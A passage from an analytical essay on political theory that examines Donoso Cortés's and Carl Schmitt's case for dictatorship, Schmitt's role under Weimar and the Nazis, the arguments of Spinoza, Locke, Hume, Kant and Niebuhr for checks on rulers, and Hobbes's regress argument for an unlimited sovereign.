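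Donoso compared revolution to a disease. He argued that officials and courts can resist separately while a society's attackers are scattered individuals, but that resistance must be concentrated in one person's hands once the attackers form political associations. Every society had known dictatorship, he claimed, and the English had it permanently, because Parliament could suspend habeas corpus or change the dynasty whenever it liked. God, he said, normally governs the universe by fixed laws but acts dictatorially when he breaks them. Donoso concluded that a party that renounced dictatorship was trying to govern with fewer means than God, which drew laughter from the left-wing benches.

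The comparison with God would justify a dictator as wise and good as God, but Donoso's own view of human beings rules out such a person. The English example hardly helps him either, because Parliament had hundreds of members who had to win one another's votes.

Donoso blamed revolutions on envy and pride rather than on hunger or tyranny. He said that agitators promise the poor they will be like the rich and promise nobles they will be like kings, much as Adam rebelled hoping to be like a god. He challenged his opponents to name a revolution made by slaves, and someone shouted "Spartacus". Haiti, where former slaves had won independence in 1804, would have been a better example. He ended by saying the choice was between a dictatorship of the dagger, from below, and a dictatorship of the sabre, from above, and he chose the sabre. His argument, like Hobbes's choice between a sovereign and civil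 war, works only if there is no third possibility.

In Schmitt's view, nobody had ever justified authoritarian rule with a more horrible account of human nature than Donoso's. Donoso wrote that if God had not become man, he would find the reptile under his foot less contemptible than a human being. This went beyond Catholic doctrine. The Council of Trent had taught in the sixteenth century that original sin injured human nature without making it worthless, and a French priest, the Abbé Gaduel, accused Donoso of exaggerating. Schmitt concedes the point of doctrine but says that Donoso was fighting atheist anarchists, who believed that people were good. That explains why Donoso exaggerated, but it is no reason to believe him. A dictator is also presumably as contemptible as other people, so on Donoso's premise it is hard to see whom a country could trust with dictatorship. Donoso himself told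 parliament that he could neither condemn dictatorship nor exercise it.

In the 1849 speech, Donoso listed the kinds of monarchy France had tried. He said divine-right monarchy had ended with Louis XVI's execution, and the last possible kind, the monarchy of prudence, had fallen with Louis Philippe in 1848. By 1851 Donoso was Spain's ambassador in Paris, where the constitution barred the president, Louis-Napoleon, from a second term. In his *Letter of October 24, 1851* (translated in 2020), Donoso wrote that only dictatorship could save France. He explained that a dictator receives his authority from the people, while a king receives it from his father. He thought the president should already have dissolved the Assembly by a coup and called the people to the polls. Louis-Napoleon did so less than six weeks later and became emperor the following year.

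Schmitt describes this as a development from legitimacy to dictatorship, and thinks Donoso merely followed de Maistre's reasoning to its conclusion. If making a decision matters more than its content, a general can make it as well as a king can. But de Maistre's king inherited fundamental laws that he could not change and might have to answer to the pope, while Donoso's dictator only had to win over the people he despised.

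Schmitt also took from Donoso his best-known insult to liberals, that they are a "discussing class". Schmitt said that if they were asked to choose between Christ and Barabbas, they would adjourn or appoint a commission of investigation. M. Blake Wilson, who translated Donoso's letter, could find the expression only once in Donoso, in that letter and in the plural. There, the discussing, or argumentative, classes are the ones who had lost to the rough classes, so it was Schmitt more than Donoso who defined liberalism this way.

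### A test for political theories

In section 7 of *The Concept of the Political* (1932, cited here from the 2007 English edition), Schmitt proposes sorting all political theories by whether they take man to be good or evil by nature. He uses "good" to mean harmless and "evil" to mean dangerous, not in a specifically moral sense. The danger may come from corruption, cowardice, stupidity, brutality or sheer vitality. Anarchists think people are good and want no state, while liberals, in his view, half agree and want society to keep the state under control. He claims that "all genuine political theories presuppose man to be evil", and names Machiavelli, Hobbes, de Maistre, Donoso and Hegel among the thinkers who held such theories.

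The claim depends on what Schmitt means by politics. Earlier in the book he argues that the distinction between friend and enemy defines politics, as the distinction between beautiful and ugly defines aesthetics. An enemy is a group that one's own group might have to fight, rather than a person one dislikes. Any dispute, whether over religion, class or trade, becomes political once it divides people so deeply that they might kill each other. If people were harmless, there could be no enemies and so no politics, and a theory that starts from harmless people is therefore not about politics.

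Schmitt thinks a state must keep peace within its borders so that its laws can apply, and that in a crisis it may have to decide who the enemy at home is. This connects the test to the exception, because the ruler who declares the emergency also names the people it is directed against.

Schmitt's reasoning is circular because he defines politics by enmity and then finds that only theories allowing for enmity are genuinely political. Someone who thinks politics is mainly about sharing out water and taxes would count different theories as political. Schmitt calls the choice between optimism and pessimism a profession of faith. He compares the political thinker to a teacher, who has to assume that people can learn, and to a theologian, who has to assume that they are sinful. But these are assumptions, not findings, and the same person can be both teachable and dangerous.

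The test also sorts liberals badly. Schmitt credits Thomas Paine with the classical formulation of their view, that society results from our needs and government from our wickedness. But Paine assumes that people are wicked, since he makes wickedness the reason for having a government. Schmitt dismisses the separation of powers as neither a theory of the state nor a basic political principle, so he never considers that someone might want to divide power because people are dangerous.

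Schmitt does apply this thought to power he dislikes. He discusses a world in which a single economic and technical organisation has replaced states, and asks who will hold its "frightening power". He says nobody may dismiss the question by assuming that things will run themselves. The same question applies to his own sovereign, who decides on emergencies and enemies with no one above him.

### Sin, animal danger and Kant

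In 1932 the philosopher Leo Strauss published a searching early criticism of the test, in notes that now appear in the English edition of Schmitt's book. Strauss argued that Schmitt uses "evil" in two senses, as moral baseness, as in the doctrine of original sin, and as the innocent dangerousness of an animal driven by hunger and fear. Schmitt rules out the moral sense, so only the animal one is left.

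Strauss then points out that an animal that can learn from injury can be educated, and nobody knows in advance how far. Hobbes thought education could do little, and supported absolute monarchy. Liberals think it can do more, and anarchists think it can do almost anything. These views differ only in degree, and we cannot tell which is right from the fact that humans are dangerous in the way animals are. To attack liberalism at the root, Schmitt would have to say that people are morally base, as de Maistre and Donoso did. But he writes about dangerousness with evident sympathy, and Strauss thinks nobody can consistently admire a trait that amounts to a need to be ruled.

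Strauss's explanation is that Schmitt was moralising without admitting it. Schmitt feared a pacified world in which people had nothing left to die for and life became entertainment, and he defended enmity because he thought it kept life serious. If so, his case for the state depends on an ideal of how people should live, although he claims ideals have no place in the matter. His case would also have little to do with protecting people from one another.

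Strauss also argues that Schmitt was wrong to treat Hobbes as an ally. Schmitt's state can require its members to die, but for Hobbes each person's claim to stay alive comes before the state and limits what it may demand, even in battle. Hobbes wanted peace, modest prosperity and harmless liberty for his subjects, and he described the state of nature to persuade people to leave it. Strauss therefore calls him the founder of liberalism. That label is somewhat generous, since Hobbes defended censorship, but Strauss is right that Hobbes's argument starts with the safety of individuals and that the state exists to protect it.

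Altshuler (2009), in *Political Realism and Political Idealism*, takes the criticism further with the example of Immanuel Kant, who held that evil is universal among human beings and also defended republican government (see "The same premise as a case for checks: Spinoza, Locke, Hume, Kant and Niebuhr"). A low view of human nature therefore does not separate Schmitt's side from the liberal one.

Altshuler suspects that Schmitt would have avoided this result by counting Kant among the believers in goodness, because Kant thought that people could improve. But that would change the test from whether people are dangerous to whether they are beyond improvement, and few thinkers have believed that they are. The Council of Trent did not, so by this standard Catholic doctrine would fall on the "good" side. Altshuler adds that Schmitt calls man a dynamic being, which fits poorly with the idea that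 people cannot change.

Schmitt may have accepted some of this criticism. Altshuler cites the scholar Heinrich Meier, who compared the editions of *The Concept of the Political* and concluded from the changes Schmitt made after Strauss's review that his real idea of evil was original sin. That would answer the complaint about innocent animals, but it would also bring back the older difficulty that original sin affects rulers as much as anyone.

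### Article 48 and the Prussian coup

Article 48, the emergency clause of the Weimar constitution, allowed the president to take "necessary measures" when public order was in serious danger. For that purpose he could temporarily suspend seven listed basic rights, including free speech and personal liberty. Most lawyers took the list to mean that he could override those seven articles of the constitution and no others. Schmitt disagreed, according to George Schwab's introduction to his translation of *Political Theology*. He argued from the drafting history that separate committees had written the sentence on necessary measures and the sentence listing the rights, and that the list limited only which basic rights the president could suspend, not what other measures he could take.

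Schmitt distinguished two kinds of dictatorship. A commissarial dictator suspends the constitution to save it, as a Roman dictator did, while a sovereign dictator uses the crisis to replace it with another. He classed the German president as a commissarial dictator. The distinction is useful but hard to maintain within his own theory, because if nobody may judge the president's emergency measures, nobody may judge whether he is saving the constitution or replacing it.

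In 1932 Schmitt warned that a party could win power legally and then deny other parties the chance to compete. He wanted to reserve an equal chance at power for parties that accepted the constitution, which would have excluded both Nazis and Communists. Schwab takes this as evidence that Schmitt was trying to save the republic. West Germany's 1949 constitution contains a similar safeguard but lets a court decide which parties to ban, whereas Schmitt had argued that the president, not a constitutional court, should be the constitution's guardian. According to the paper *Carl Schmitt*, his defence of the constitution in these years is at times barely distinguishable from a call for a more authoritarian constitution.

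The dispute became practical on 20 July 1932, when Chancellor Franz von Papen used an emergency decree under Article 48 to remove Prussia's ministers and take over their powers, including command of the police. Prussia contained about three-fifths of Germany's people and was still run by a caretaker government led by Social Democrats. Papen acted after a deadly street battle at Altona, near Hamburg. Prussia sued, and Schmitt was one of the lawyers who defended the national government before the constitutional court in Leipzig. Ten years earlier he had written that Article 48 was the real test of whether the German states were states at all.

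In October the court ruled that Prussia had not failed in its legal duties and that its ministers still represented it in the upper chamber of parliament, but it let the national government keep the powers it had taken. Judges had reviewed an emergency, which is difficult to explain on Schmitt's theory, and Papen's government had argued its case before them. But the ministers never regained effective control of their offices. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his associate Hermann Göring took charge of the Prussian police and used them against the Nazis' opponents.

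A month later, after a fire at the parliament building, President Hindenburg suspended all seven listed rights at the request of Hitler's government. They remained suspended until the regime fell in 1945. Since the decree kept to the list, the stricter reading of Article 48 would not have prevented the suspension. The article allowed these rights to be suspended only "temporarily", but nobody could enforce that limit.

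### The 1934 article and the question of blame

Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in May 1933. Between 30 June and 2 July 1934, Hitler had at least 85 people killed without trial, among them leaders of his own storm troopers and the former chancellor Kurt von Schleicher, whose aides Schmitt had advised in 1932. The cabinet then passed a law declaring the killings legal as the state's self-defence. Schmitt went further in his article "The Führer Protects the Law", arguing that Hitler had acted as the nation's supreme judge, so the killings were themselves an act of justice.

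Schmitt's 1934 position resembles his theory in *Political Theology* (1922), in which the sovereign decides that there is an emergency and does whatever he thinks it requires. But in the earlier theory the law is suspended while the sovereign acts, so his measures are at least distinct from ordinary justice. In 1934 Schmitt removed that distinction and treated the leader's decision as a verdict.

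Scholars disagree about whether Schmitt's theory led him to support the Nazis. According to *Carl Schmitt*, Joseph Bendersky and Schwab attribute his conduct to ambition. He had not supported the Nazis before they took power, and rivals who saw him as a turncoat helped push him out of his influential positions in 1936, when an SS newspaper also attacked him. Schmitt also had to revise his theory. In a preface dated November 1933, he wrote that a thinker who focuses on the momentary decision risks missing the "stable content" of a great political movement, and he added a third kind of legal thinking, based on institutions. He would have had less reason to change the old theory if it had suited the new regime.

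David Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman argue that Schmitt's hostility to liberal law and his antisemitism already disposed him to support Hitler. After 1933 he campaigned to rid German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. The reissue of *Political Theology* omitted favourable references to Erich Kaufmann, a Jewish former friend, though Schwab points out that it kept those to Hans Kelsen.

In 1932 Schmitt used the theory to urge Hindenburg to act against the Nazis, so it did not require him to support Hitler, and someone else could have gone on using it against them. But once Hitler held the power to decide, the theory gave Schmitt no grounds for objecting to what Hitler decided. Schmitt's sovereign breaks no rule, because his decision comes before the rules. Bodin's king, by contrast, breaks God's law when he murders a subject, and Hobbes's subject may fight the men who come to kill him.

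### Hobbes and the private conscience

Schmitt always admired Hobbes's exchange of protection for obedience. In *The Concept of the Political* he says that "I protect, therefore I oblige" is to the state what "I think, therefore I am" was to Descartes. He argues that if a party protects its members better than the state does, they will know to obey the party, and the state becomes an appendage of the parties. This was a fair description of German streets in 1932, when several parties had their own uniformed fighters.

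In 1938 Schmitt published a book on Hobbes's *Leviathan* to explain why the state Hobbes imagined had decayed. He blamed a concession Hobbes had made about religion. Hobbes's sovereign controls what people profess in public but leaves them free to believe or disbelieve in private. Schmitt called this freedom the "seed of death" that destroyed the Leviathan from within. As Stanton explains the argument, people came to see the state as a machine for satisfying their private wants, and groups then fought for control of it until it could no longer protect anyone. Schmitt blamed Spinoza and later Jewish writers in particular for expanding this private freedom, which was in keeping with his other writing of the period.

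Stanton thinks that Schmitt misunderstood Hobbes's individualism, which he calls an illusion, but that Schmitt was right to see in Hobbes a state that stands above society and alone decides who its enemies are. Some readers, such as Ronald Beiner, think Schmitt favoured a theocratic state that would command belief as well as worship. Gowda (2024) replies in *Above Good and Evil* that Schmitt never describes how a state could control consciences, and that his book shows that seeking peace by silencing political opinion is futile.

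Schmitt's history gives private belief a large role. Hobbes left it alone partly because he thought no one can believe on command, and if he was right, no sovereign could have controlled it. And the people who brought down the Weimar Republic voiced their opinions openly. Its most dangerous enemies held public rallies, and the president appointed one of them, Hitler, chancellor.

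## The same premise as a case for checks: Spinoza, Locke, Hume, Kant and Niebuhr

Schmitt hardly asked how dangerous his own sovereign might be. Other writers with a low view of human beings argued that every ruler is as dangerous as anyone else, so no one should have unchecked power.

These writers wanted checks, meaning arrangements that let some holders of power block, judge or remove others. James Madison's *Federalist* 51 (1788) is the best-known statement of this view, but the argument is more than a century older.

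### Spinoza: no state should depend on good faith

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza kept nearly all of Hobbes's psychology. In his *Political Treatise*, unfinished at his death in 1677, he writes that people envy anyone who is doing well and prefer vengeance to mercy. Everyone wants to be first, and whoever wins a quarrel takes more pride in hurting the loser than in any good he has done himself. People believe that religion tells them to love their neighbours, but he thinks this belief is strong only on deathbeds and in churches, where nobody does business. He concludes that people are enemies by nature.

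Spinoza rejects original sin as an explanation for this. If the first man had a sound mind, he asks, how could he have been foolish enough to fall? And if the Devil deceived him, who deceived the Devil? He compares the passions to heat, cold and storms, which are inconvenient but have causes that people can study. He also agrees with Hobbes that citizens must obey laws they think unfair, because anyone allowed to interpret the law for himself could excuse whatever he did.

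Spinoza disagrees with Hobbes about what follows for rulers. He argues that a state will not last if its safety depends on anyone's good faith, so its institutions have to make officials act properly whether they follow reason or passion. Nobody is always alert, and even a strong mind sometimes gives way, especially when it most needs its strength. He concludes that it is foolish to expect a ruler never to be greedy, envious or ambitious, when nobody can expect this of himself and the ruler faces the strongest temptations every day.

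Luther had said that mobs have no idea of moderation, and Spinoza knew people who said much the same of commoners in general. Spinoza replies that everyone has the same nature. Anyone is proud when he is master and terrorises others when he has nothing to fear from them. Power and refinement deceive us into thinking otherwise, so we excuse in a nobleman what we condemn in a labourer. Spinoza adds that if common people judge public affairs badly, it is partly because their rulers act in secret and leave them to guess.

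Absolute power also gives a king new reasons to do harm. Spinoza says that such a king fears his own citizens more than foreign enemies, so he plots against those who are famous for wisdom or powerful through wealth. He even fears his sons if they are able, and has them raised so that they will not threaten him. Hobbes's argument from distrust therefore applies to the king too, since he has reason to strike first at anyone who might replace him.

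Spinoza answers the objection that the Turkish sultans had ruled absolutely for a very long time, while popular governments were always having rebellions. He says that if slavery counts as peace, nothing is more wretched than peace. He adds that parents and children quarrel more than masters and slaves do, but no one improves a household by enslaving the children. This is a good reason not to judge a state only by how quiet it is, but it doesn't answer Hobbes's point, because Hobbes cared about how many people die when order fails.

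Spinoza describes a monarchy that would not rely on the king's virtue. The king takes advice from a large council of citizens aged at least 50, who serve for no more than five years. He may choose only among opinions that have won at least 100 votes, so bribing one or two counsellors achieves nothing. The citizens themselves form the army, and no general commands it for more than a year.

Bodin said a sovereign cannot bind himself in a matter that depends on his own will. Spinoza answers with the story of Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. When he then ordered them to untie him, they obeyed his earlier command by refusing. Likewise, ministers who refuse an order that breaks the fundamental laws are obeying the king's settled will. Bodin was still partly right, because Ulysses could not have bound himself alone,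 and the plan worked only because his crew were willing to disobey him.

Spinoza therefore thinks people do better to hand over their rights unconditionally than to accept empty guarantees of liberty, which he says prepare the way for slavery. His main example of a real limit is Aragon, where a council called the Seventeen could overturn any judgment against a citizen, even one by the king. He says the kingdom's liberties lasted a very long time. King Ferdinand refused to abolish them because he thought the kingdom was safer when neither king nor subjects could overpower the other. Philip II later oppressed the Aragonese cruelly, and they kept little more than the words and rituals of freedom.

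Aragon is a useful counterexample to Bodin's Denmark, where sharing power had supposedly ended all secure peace, but both are single cases picked to suit an argument. Aragon also supports the gloomier half of Spinoza's view, since its old rights gave little protection against a king who had the resources of a much larger empire.

However, Spinoza does not object to absolute authority as such. In his chapter on aristocracy, he says that every decision of a large enough council ought to be law, and that truly absolute rule, if it exists, is rule by the whole multitude. He thinks bad passions pull people in different directions, so a large assembly can agree only on what is honourable or at least appears so. This is too hopeful, because a large assembly protects better against one man's greed than against a prejudice that most people hold. Thousands of people can hate the same minority, and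 persecuting it may look honourable to all of them.

### Locke: foxes and lions

The English philosopher John Locke had a milder view of people than Spinoza did. He thought that even without government, people could know by reason that they should not harm one another, and that each of them had a right to punish anyone who did. But in section 13 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), he grants that people favour themselves and their friends, and that passion and revenge carry them too far in punishing others. He therefore agrees that government is the proper remedy.

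Locke then asks his opponents to remember that absolute monarchs "are but men". The trouble with the state of nature is that people judge their own cases, but an absolute monarch does the same, and nobody may question him. Locke thinks people are better off in the state of nature, where at least they need not submit to someone else's unjust will, and where a man who judges wrongly has to answer for it to everyone else. Luther had told the peasants that no one may be judge in his own case, and Locke applies the same rule to kings.

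In section 93 Locke answers the objection that an absolute king gives his subjects laws and courts. He accepts that such a king settles disputes among his subjects, but says the king need not do so out of love for them. An owner also keeps his animals from hurting one another, because he profits from their work. If anyone asks what protects the subjects from the king himself, the king's defenders say that even asking deserves death. Locke says they reason as if people had left the state of nature by agreeing that everyone except one man should live under laws, while he kept all his natural liberty and gained power and impunity. In Locke's view, this assumes that people are foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be "devoured by lions".

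Locke's argument answers de Maistre's defence of kings as disinterested judges, which came more than a century later. Locke's description also represents Hobbes fairly, since Hobbes says that subjects lay down their natural right while the sovereign keeps his.

Locke's lion illustrates the size of the danger better than its frequency. In section 137 he says that someone exposed to the arbitrary will of one man with 100,000 others at his command is much worse off than someone exposed to 100,000 separate men. Hobbes could reply that the 100,000 attack one another every day, while a ruler who is secure and well fed may leave most of his subjects alone. Frequent small attacks might then do more harm in total than a rare large one. Locke doesn't count either kind of loss (see "Which is more dangerous, weak government or unchecked government?").

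Locke's own remedy starts with lawmakers who go home after making the laws and have to live under them. In section 143 he adds that the same people should not also carry out the laws, because having both powers would tempt human frailty too much. If rulers betray their trust anyway, the people may judge and resist them. Bodin had warned that if subjects had this right, any king who raised taxes would look like a tyrant. Locke answers in section 225 that people put up with many mistakes and bad laws, and rise only after a long series of abuses. He gives little evidence for this prediction.

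### Hume: institutions fit for knaves

Spinoza and Locke both believed that rulers would abuse unchecked power. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that a constitution should guard against abuse even if most people are fairly honest. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he reports a maxim of political writers that anyone designing a government should suppose every man to be "a knave" who cares only for his private interest. Otherwise, people must rely on the goodwill of their rulers, which is no security at all. Hume accepts the maxim but finds it strange that something can be true in politics and "false in fact". The American statesman Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim from him.

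Such a rule is not contradictory. A bank manager who requires two clerks to open the vault need not think that either of them is a thief. The rule takes the honest clerks a little more time, but the bank could lose everything by trusting the wrong clerk. The drawback is that if one clerk falls ill, the vault stays shut, and defenders of strong government worry about this kind of delay in an emergency.

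Hume also thinks that people behave worse in politics than in private life. A man acting alone cares what others think of him, but a party member can count on his own side to approve whatever helps it, and he soon learns to despise his opponents' complaints. Majority voting makes this worse, because if self-interest moves 51 of a senate's 100 members, the senate acts as if none of them cared about the public. Parties are a problem for Spinoza's faith in large councils, because they give people a way to agree on something bad.

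Hume's solution is to divide power so that each body, by pursuing its own interest, also serves the public. He then tests this on Britain, where it seems to fail because only the House of Commons could grant money, and it could have taken the king's powers one by one by attaching conditions to each grant. Hume says Cicero or Tacitus would have expected it to do so, since ambitious men never have enough power. He explains that it had not done so because, although the house as a whole would have gained, most of its members would have lost, since the king had so many offices to give away. Critics called this influence corruption, and Hume thought some of it was necessary, though he did not defend outright bribery.

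The explanation has a weak point, which Hume himself mentions. He says the king can always use his offices to preserve the constitution when he also has the help of the "honest and disinterested part of the house". Suppose there are 100 members and the king has attractive offices for 35 of them. The votes of these 35 knaves are not enough for a majority, so he needs 16 more from members who want to preserve the constitution for its own sake.

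Hume admits that no one could fix the right amount of royal influence, because the same offices give an able king too much power and a feeble one too little. The balance he described did not last, because the Commons took over most of the crown's powers in later generations. By then its members had to face a much larger electorate, so Britain did not end up with the unlimited assembly that Hume's argument would have led Cicero to fear.

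In an essay reprinted in *On Government*, Hume says that every government requires a great sacrifice of liberty, but that authority perhaps ought never to become "quite entire and uncontroulable".

### Kant: the master who needs a master

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant argues in the sixth proposition of *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) that man is an animal who needs a master when he lives among others of his kind. As a reasonable being he wants a law that limits everyone's freedom, but his selfish impulses tempt him to exempt himself. He therefore needs someone to break his will and force him to obey. That master must also be human, so he needs a master too. Kant doubted that anyone could fully solve this problem.

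Kant thinks an elected assembly has the same problem, because each member will abuse his freedom if nobody above him enforces the law. The highest authority would have to be human and yet be just with nobody to compel him. A supervisor over him would raise the same problem. Kant concludes that a complete solution is impossible, since nobody can build anything perfectly straight from the "crooked wood" of which people are made.

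People can still get closer to a solution. Kant says this would take a correct idea of a good constitution, long experience, and a good will ready to accept it. He expects all three to come together very late, after many failures.

Kant's argument assumes that only someone with authority over a ruler can restrain him. But two officials with the power to prosecute each other are both restrained, though nobody is above them. Kant shows that no single person or body can safely hold final authority, but not that several cannot restrain one another. Defenders of absolute sovereignty say that any arrangement of mutual restraint collapses (see "Does order need one final authority that no one can judge?").

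Kant was more optimistic than Hobbes about what selfishness can do for people who live under law. He says trees in a forest grow straight because each has to reach past the others for air and sunlight, while a tree that stands alone grows crooked. He meant citizens, who develop their talents by competing, but the comparison works at least as well for rulers, since an absolute king has no competitors.

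In his 1793 essay on the "common saying" that something may be right in theory but useless in practice, Kant rejects Hobbes's claim that a sovereign can do a subject no injustice. He holds that subjects have rights against their ruler that they cannot give up. But they may never act as the ruler's master by enforcing those rights with violence, even if he has broken the original contract and become a tyrant. If the people and the ruler disagree about whether he has wronged them, neither may judge its own case. Someone above the ruler would have to decide, and then the ruler would not be the head of state. Subjects may complain openly but do no more, and Kant thought the freedom to publish was their only safeguard.

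Kant's position is less inconsistent than it looks. A ruler may need a master, but a crowd of rebels may not be fit to be one, since they come from the same crooked wood. But the rule against judging one's own cause also counts against a ruler who crushes a protest against himself. Freedom to publish is also a weak safeguard against the rulers who most need restraining, because they are the most likely to take it away. Kant later favoured separating the power to make laws from the power to carry them out, which gives people some protection before it comes to revolt.

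### Niebuhr's charge of inconsistent pessimism

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made the most direct attack on the pessimists who had defended absolute rule. He wrote *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (Niebuhr, 1944) during the Second World War, when he feared that the Nazis had discredited democracy along with the hopeful view of human nature that usually went with it. He set out to defend democracy without that optimism. His "children of darkness" are cynics who recognise no law beyond their own interest. The "children of light" believe in a higher law but underestimate the strength of self-interest, especially their own.

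Niebuhr thought that liberals had been foolish to give up the doctrine of original sin. He took it to mean that self-love corrupts every human achievement, including the highest ideals. In his view, people want power and glory as well as survival, and whoever has power tries to protect it by getting more. He therefore criticises Locke for treating self-interest mainly as self-preservation. The criticism fits the passage he quotes, but Locke's ruler in section 93 has been spoiled by impunity and wants much more than survival.

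According to Niebuhr, undemocratic theories give the ruler uncontrolled power because people are unjust, but their pessimism "is not consistent" because they do not apply it to the ruler. If people tend to treat others unjustly, he argues, power makes them worse. He says Hobbes and Luther left government nothing to do but repress people and provided no checks on the ambitions of those who govern. In his view, their fear of anarchy ended in "connivance with tyranny". He also calls their pessimism too consistent, meaning that they credited ordinary people with almost no inner restraint, although people do have some capacity for justice.

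Taken literally, the charge of inconsistency is wrong about Luther, who expected most princes to be fools or scoundrels.

It is also wrong about Hobbes, who conceded that sovereigns have irregular passions and can commit iniquity. Niebuhr cites a sentence from chapter 19 of *Leviathan* in which Hobbes says that a monarch's private interest is the same as the public's. Just before that sentence, however, Hobbes says that anyone who governs cares at least as much about his own good and his family's as about the common good, and usually chooses the private good when the two conflict, because passions are commonly stronger than reason. Hobbes's argument for monarchy may be bad, but it doesn't assume a good king. He expects rulers to be selfish and prefers a monarch because a monarch will suffer if his subjects are poor.

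A more accurate criticism would be that these writers knew rulers were wicked but misjudged the consequences. Hobbes thought rulers did less harm than civil war. Luther thought revolt was worse than tyranny, because God had forbidden it and mobs do more damage than tyrants. Both positions are consistent, since someone can distrust rulers and still think the alternative is worse. To refute Hobbes, a critic has to show that unchecked rulers do more harm than he thought, or that a court or parliament can restrain them without causing the war he feared.

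The original charge fits Schmitt better, since he judged other people's theories by whether they assumed humans are dangerous but hardly applied that test to his own sovereign. Hobbes is also uneven in his pessimism. He plans for the worst neighbour, but with the sovereign he relies on the fact that rulers normally gain when their subjects prosper. Under Hume's maxim, he would also plan for the worst king.

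Niebuhr points out that optimists can make the same mistake about rulers. Rousseau believed in a general will that reconciles everyone's interests, which obscured the fact that some group always has to put that will into words. Marxists expected the struggle for domination to end with the class system, so they did not foresee that a new ruling group would arise under socialism. Niebuhr concludes that no church, government or body of experts should be exempt from criticism, because all of them make errors and exemption makes them worse. De Maistre would have had to reject this, since he wanted both pope and king to be beyond accusation.

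### What checks need besides distrust

Distrust is a reason to have checks, but it does not make them work. Suppose a minister plans to steal 1,000 coins, and the treasury pays 100 to any auditor who exposes him. If there are three auditors who care only about money, he can buy their silence for a little over 300. With ten such auditors, the bribes would cost him more than he could steal. This is Spinoza's method, and it works up to a point even if nobody is honest. But the minister could also threaten the auditors, or offer them a share of a bigger theft. A single auditor who could not be bought or frightened would stop him more reliably, provided that the judges and constables did their jobs.

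Most of these writers saw that a constitution needs some honest or well-meaning people. Hume relied on the honest members of the House of Commons, and Kant in 1784 required a good will. Kant may have changed his mind, because eleven years later he wrote in *Perpetual Peace* that even a nation of devils could organise a state if they were intelligent. Niebuhr wrote that people's capacity for justice makes democracy possible, while their "inclination to injustice makes democracy necessary".

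Defenders of absolute rule can fairly reply that if people are bad enough, there will be too few honest auditors and judges for checks to work. Niebuhr more or less agrees, since he says that complete pessimism about people's capacity for justice always leads to absolutist theories. The case for checks therefore has to assume that people are bad enough to need checks, but that enough of them are honest to run them.

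Pessimism about human nature is also a problem for the absolutists, because their sovereign has to find his officers among the same people. As Spinoza observes, a king cannot frighten everyone by himself, and his power depends on how many soldiers he has and how loyal they are. If nobody in the country will do his duty unless someone stronger is watching, neither will the king's guards.

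## Does order need one final authority that no one can judge?

Niebuhr and the other defenders of checks thought that distrust of rulers was reason enough to limit them. But Hobbes argued that nobody can limit a sovereign, however good or bad that sovereign is, because whoever did would be the sovereign instead. If this regress argument is right, someone will always hold unlimited power, and people can only choose who it is.

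### A judge above the judge

Hobbes states the argument twice in *Leviathan*. In chapter 20, he says that anyone who thinks sovereign power too great and tries to reduce it must submit to a power that can limit it, "that is to say, to a greater". In chapter 29, he attacks the doctrine that sovereigns must obey the civil law. He says that putting the laws above the sovereign also puts above him a judge who can punish him, and that this judge is a new sovereign. By the same reasoning, a third must punish the second, "and so continually without end".

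The argument has five steps:

1. A limit on a ruler achieves nothing unless someone can decide whether he has broken it.
2. If the ruler decides, he has no real limit.
3. If every subject decides for himself, subjects will disagree and end up fighting.
4. If someone else decides and nobody can overrule the decision, that person is the real sovereign and has no limit.
5. If somebody can overrule it, the same problem arises for that somebody.

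The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that Hobbes can accept the fourth step without weakening his position. A court that could overrule the king on everything would itself be an absolute sovereign.

In chapter 29, Hobbes also argues against dividing power. In a "mixed monarchy", an assembly controls taxes, one man commands the army, and new laws need the consent of both and of a third body. Hobbes says this is three factions rather than a government. He compares it to a man he had once seen with another man growing out of his side, who had his own head, arms and stomach, and says a third man on the other side would have made the comparison exact. Unlike the regress argument, which is a point of logic, his claim that three such bodies will ruin each other is a prediction that historical evidence could prove wrong.

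Hobbes adds that limits on a king give foreigners a chance to interfere. The pope supported Thomas Becket against Henry II, and the French supported the barons against King John. Limits can also stop a state from doing what it needs to do. The Athenians made it a capital crime to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis, so Solon pretended to be mad when he proposed it. This limit was a nuisance, but Athens got round it without a civil war.

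### King against Parliament

The mixed monarchy Hobbes describes is plainly England, where he thought the civil war had proved him right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes*, Parliament refused Charles I money for a war in 1626, so he forced individual subjects to lend it to him. In the 1630s he collected ship money, a levy for the navy, without Parliament's consent. The judges upheld the levy seven to five in 1638, but Parliament annulled their judgment in 1641. In 1642 both sides claimed command of the militia. Men all over the country received contradictory orders from two authorities they were used to obeying, and nobody had the authority over both King and Parliament to decide which order was lawful.

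This fits the regress argument well. But Charles had also governed for eleven years without calling a Parliament, so the war may have come from his attempt to escape limits on his power rather than from the limits themselves. Hobbes's other main example, the fall of the Roman Republic, is weaker. He blames the fall on the division of power between senate and people, but the Republic had lasted nearly four centuries before the first of the seditions he lists.

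### Limits in a circle

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka, in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), accepted much of Hobbes's case for government but thought the regress argument failed because it assumes that each judge needs a new judge above him. The limits could instead run in a circle. For example, a court can strike down parliament's laws, a president chooses the judges, and parliament can remove the president. Each body has the last word on only some matters, so the country has no sovereign in Hobbes's sense.

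Hobbes would ask who decides where one body's powers end and another's begin. If the court decides, it could gradually claim every power. The usual answer is that the court depends on parliament for its budget and on the president for police, so it cannot go far without their cooperation. *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government*, a chapter on Hobbes's argument, argues that a system like that of the United States may escape the regress if definite rules govern it. That condition is hard to meet because any constitution has gaps, and Schmitt built his theory of the exception on them.

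Kavka's circle shows that limited government is logically possible, but not that a president who loses in court will obey the judgment.

### Rules that officials accept

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that Hobbes should have looked for final authority in a rule rather than a person. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagines a country where King Rex makes the laws and takes orders from nobody. Everyone accepts that Rex's enactments are law, but his power has a legal limit, because any enactment that banishes native inhabitants or allows imprisonment without trial is void.

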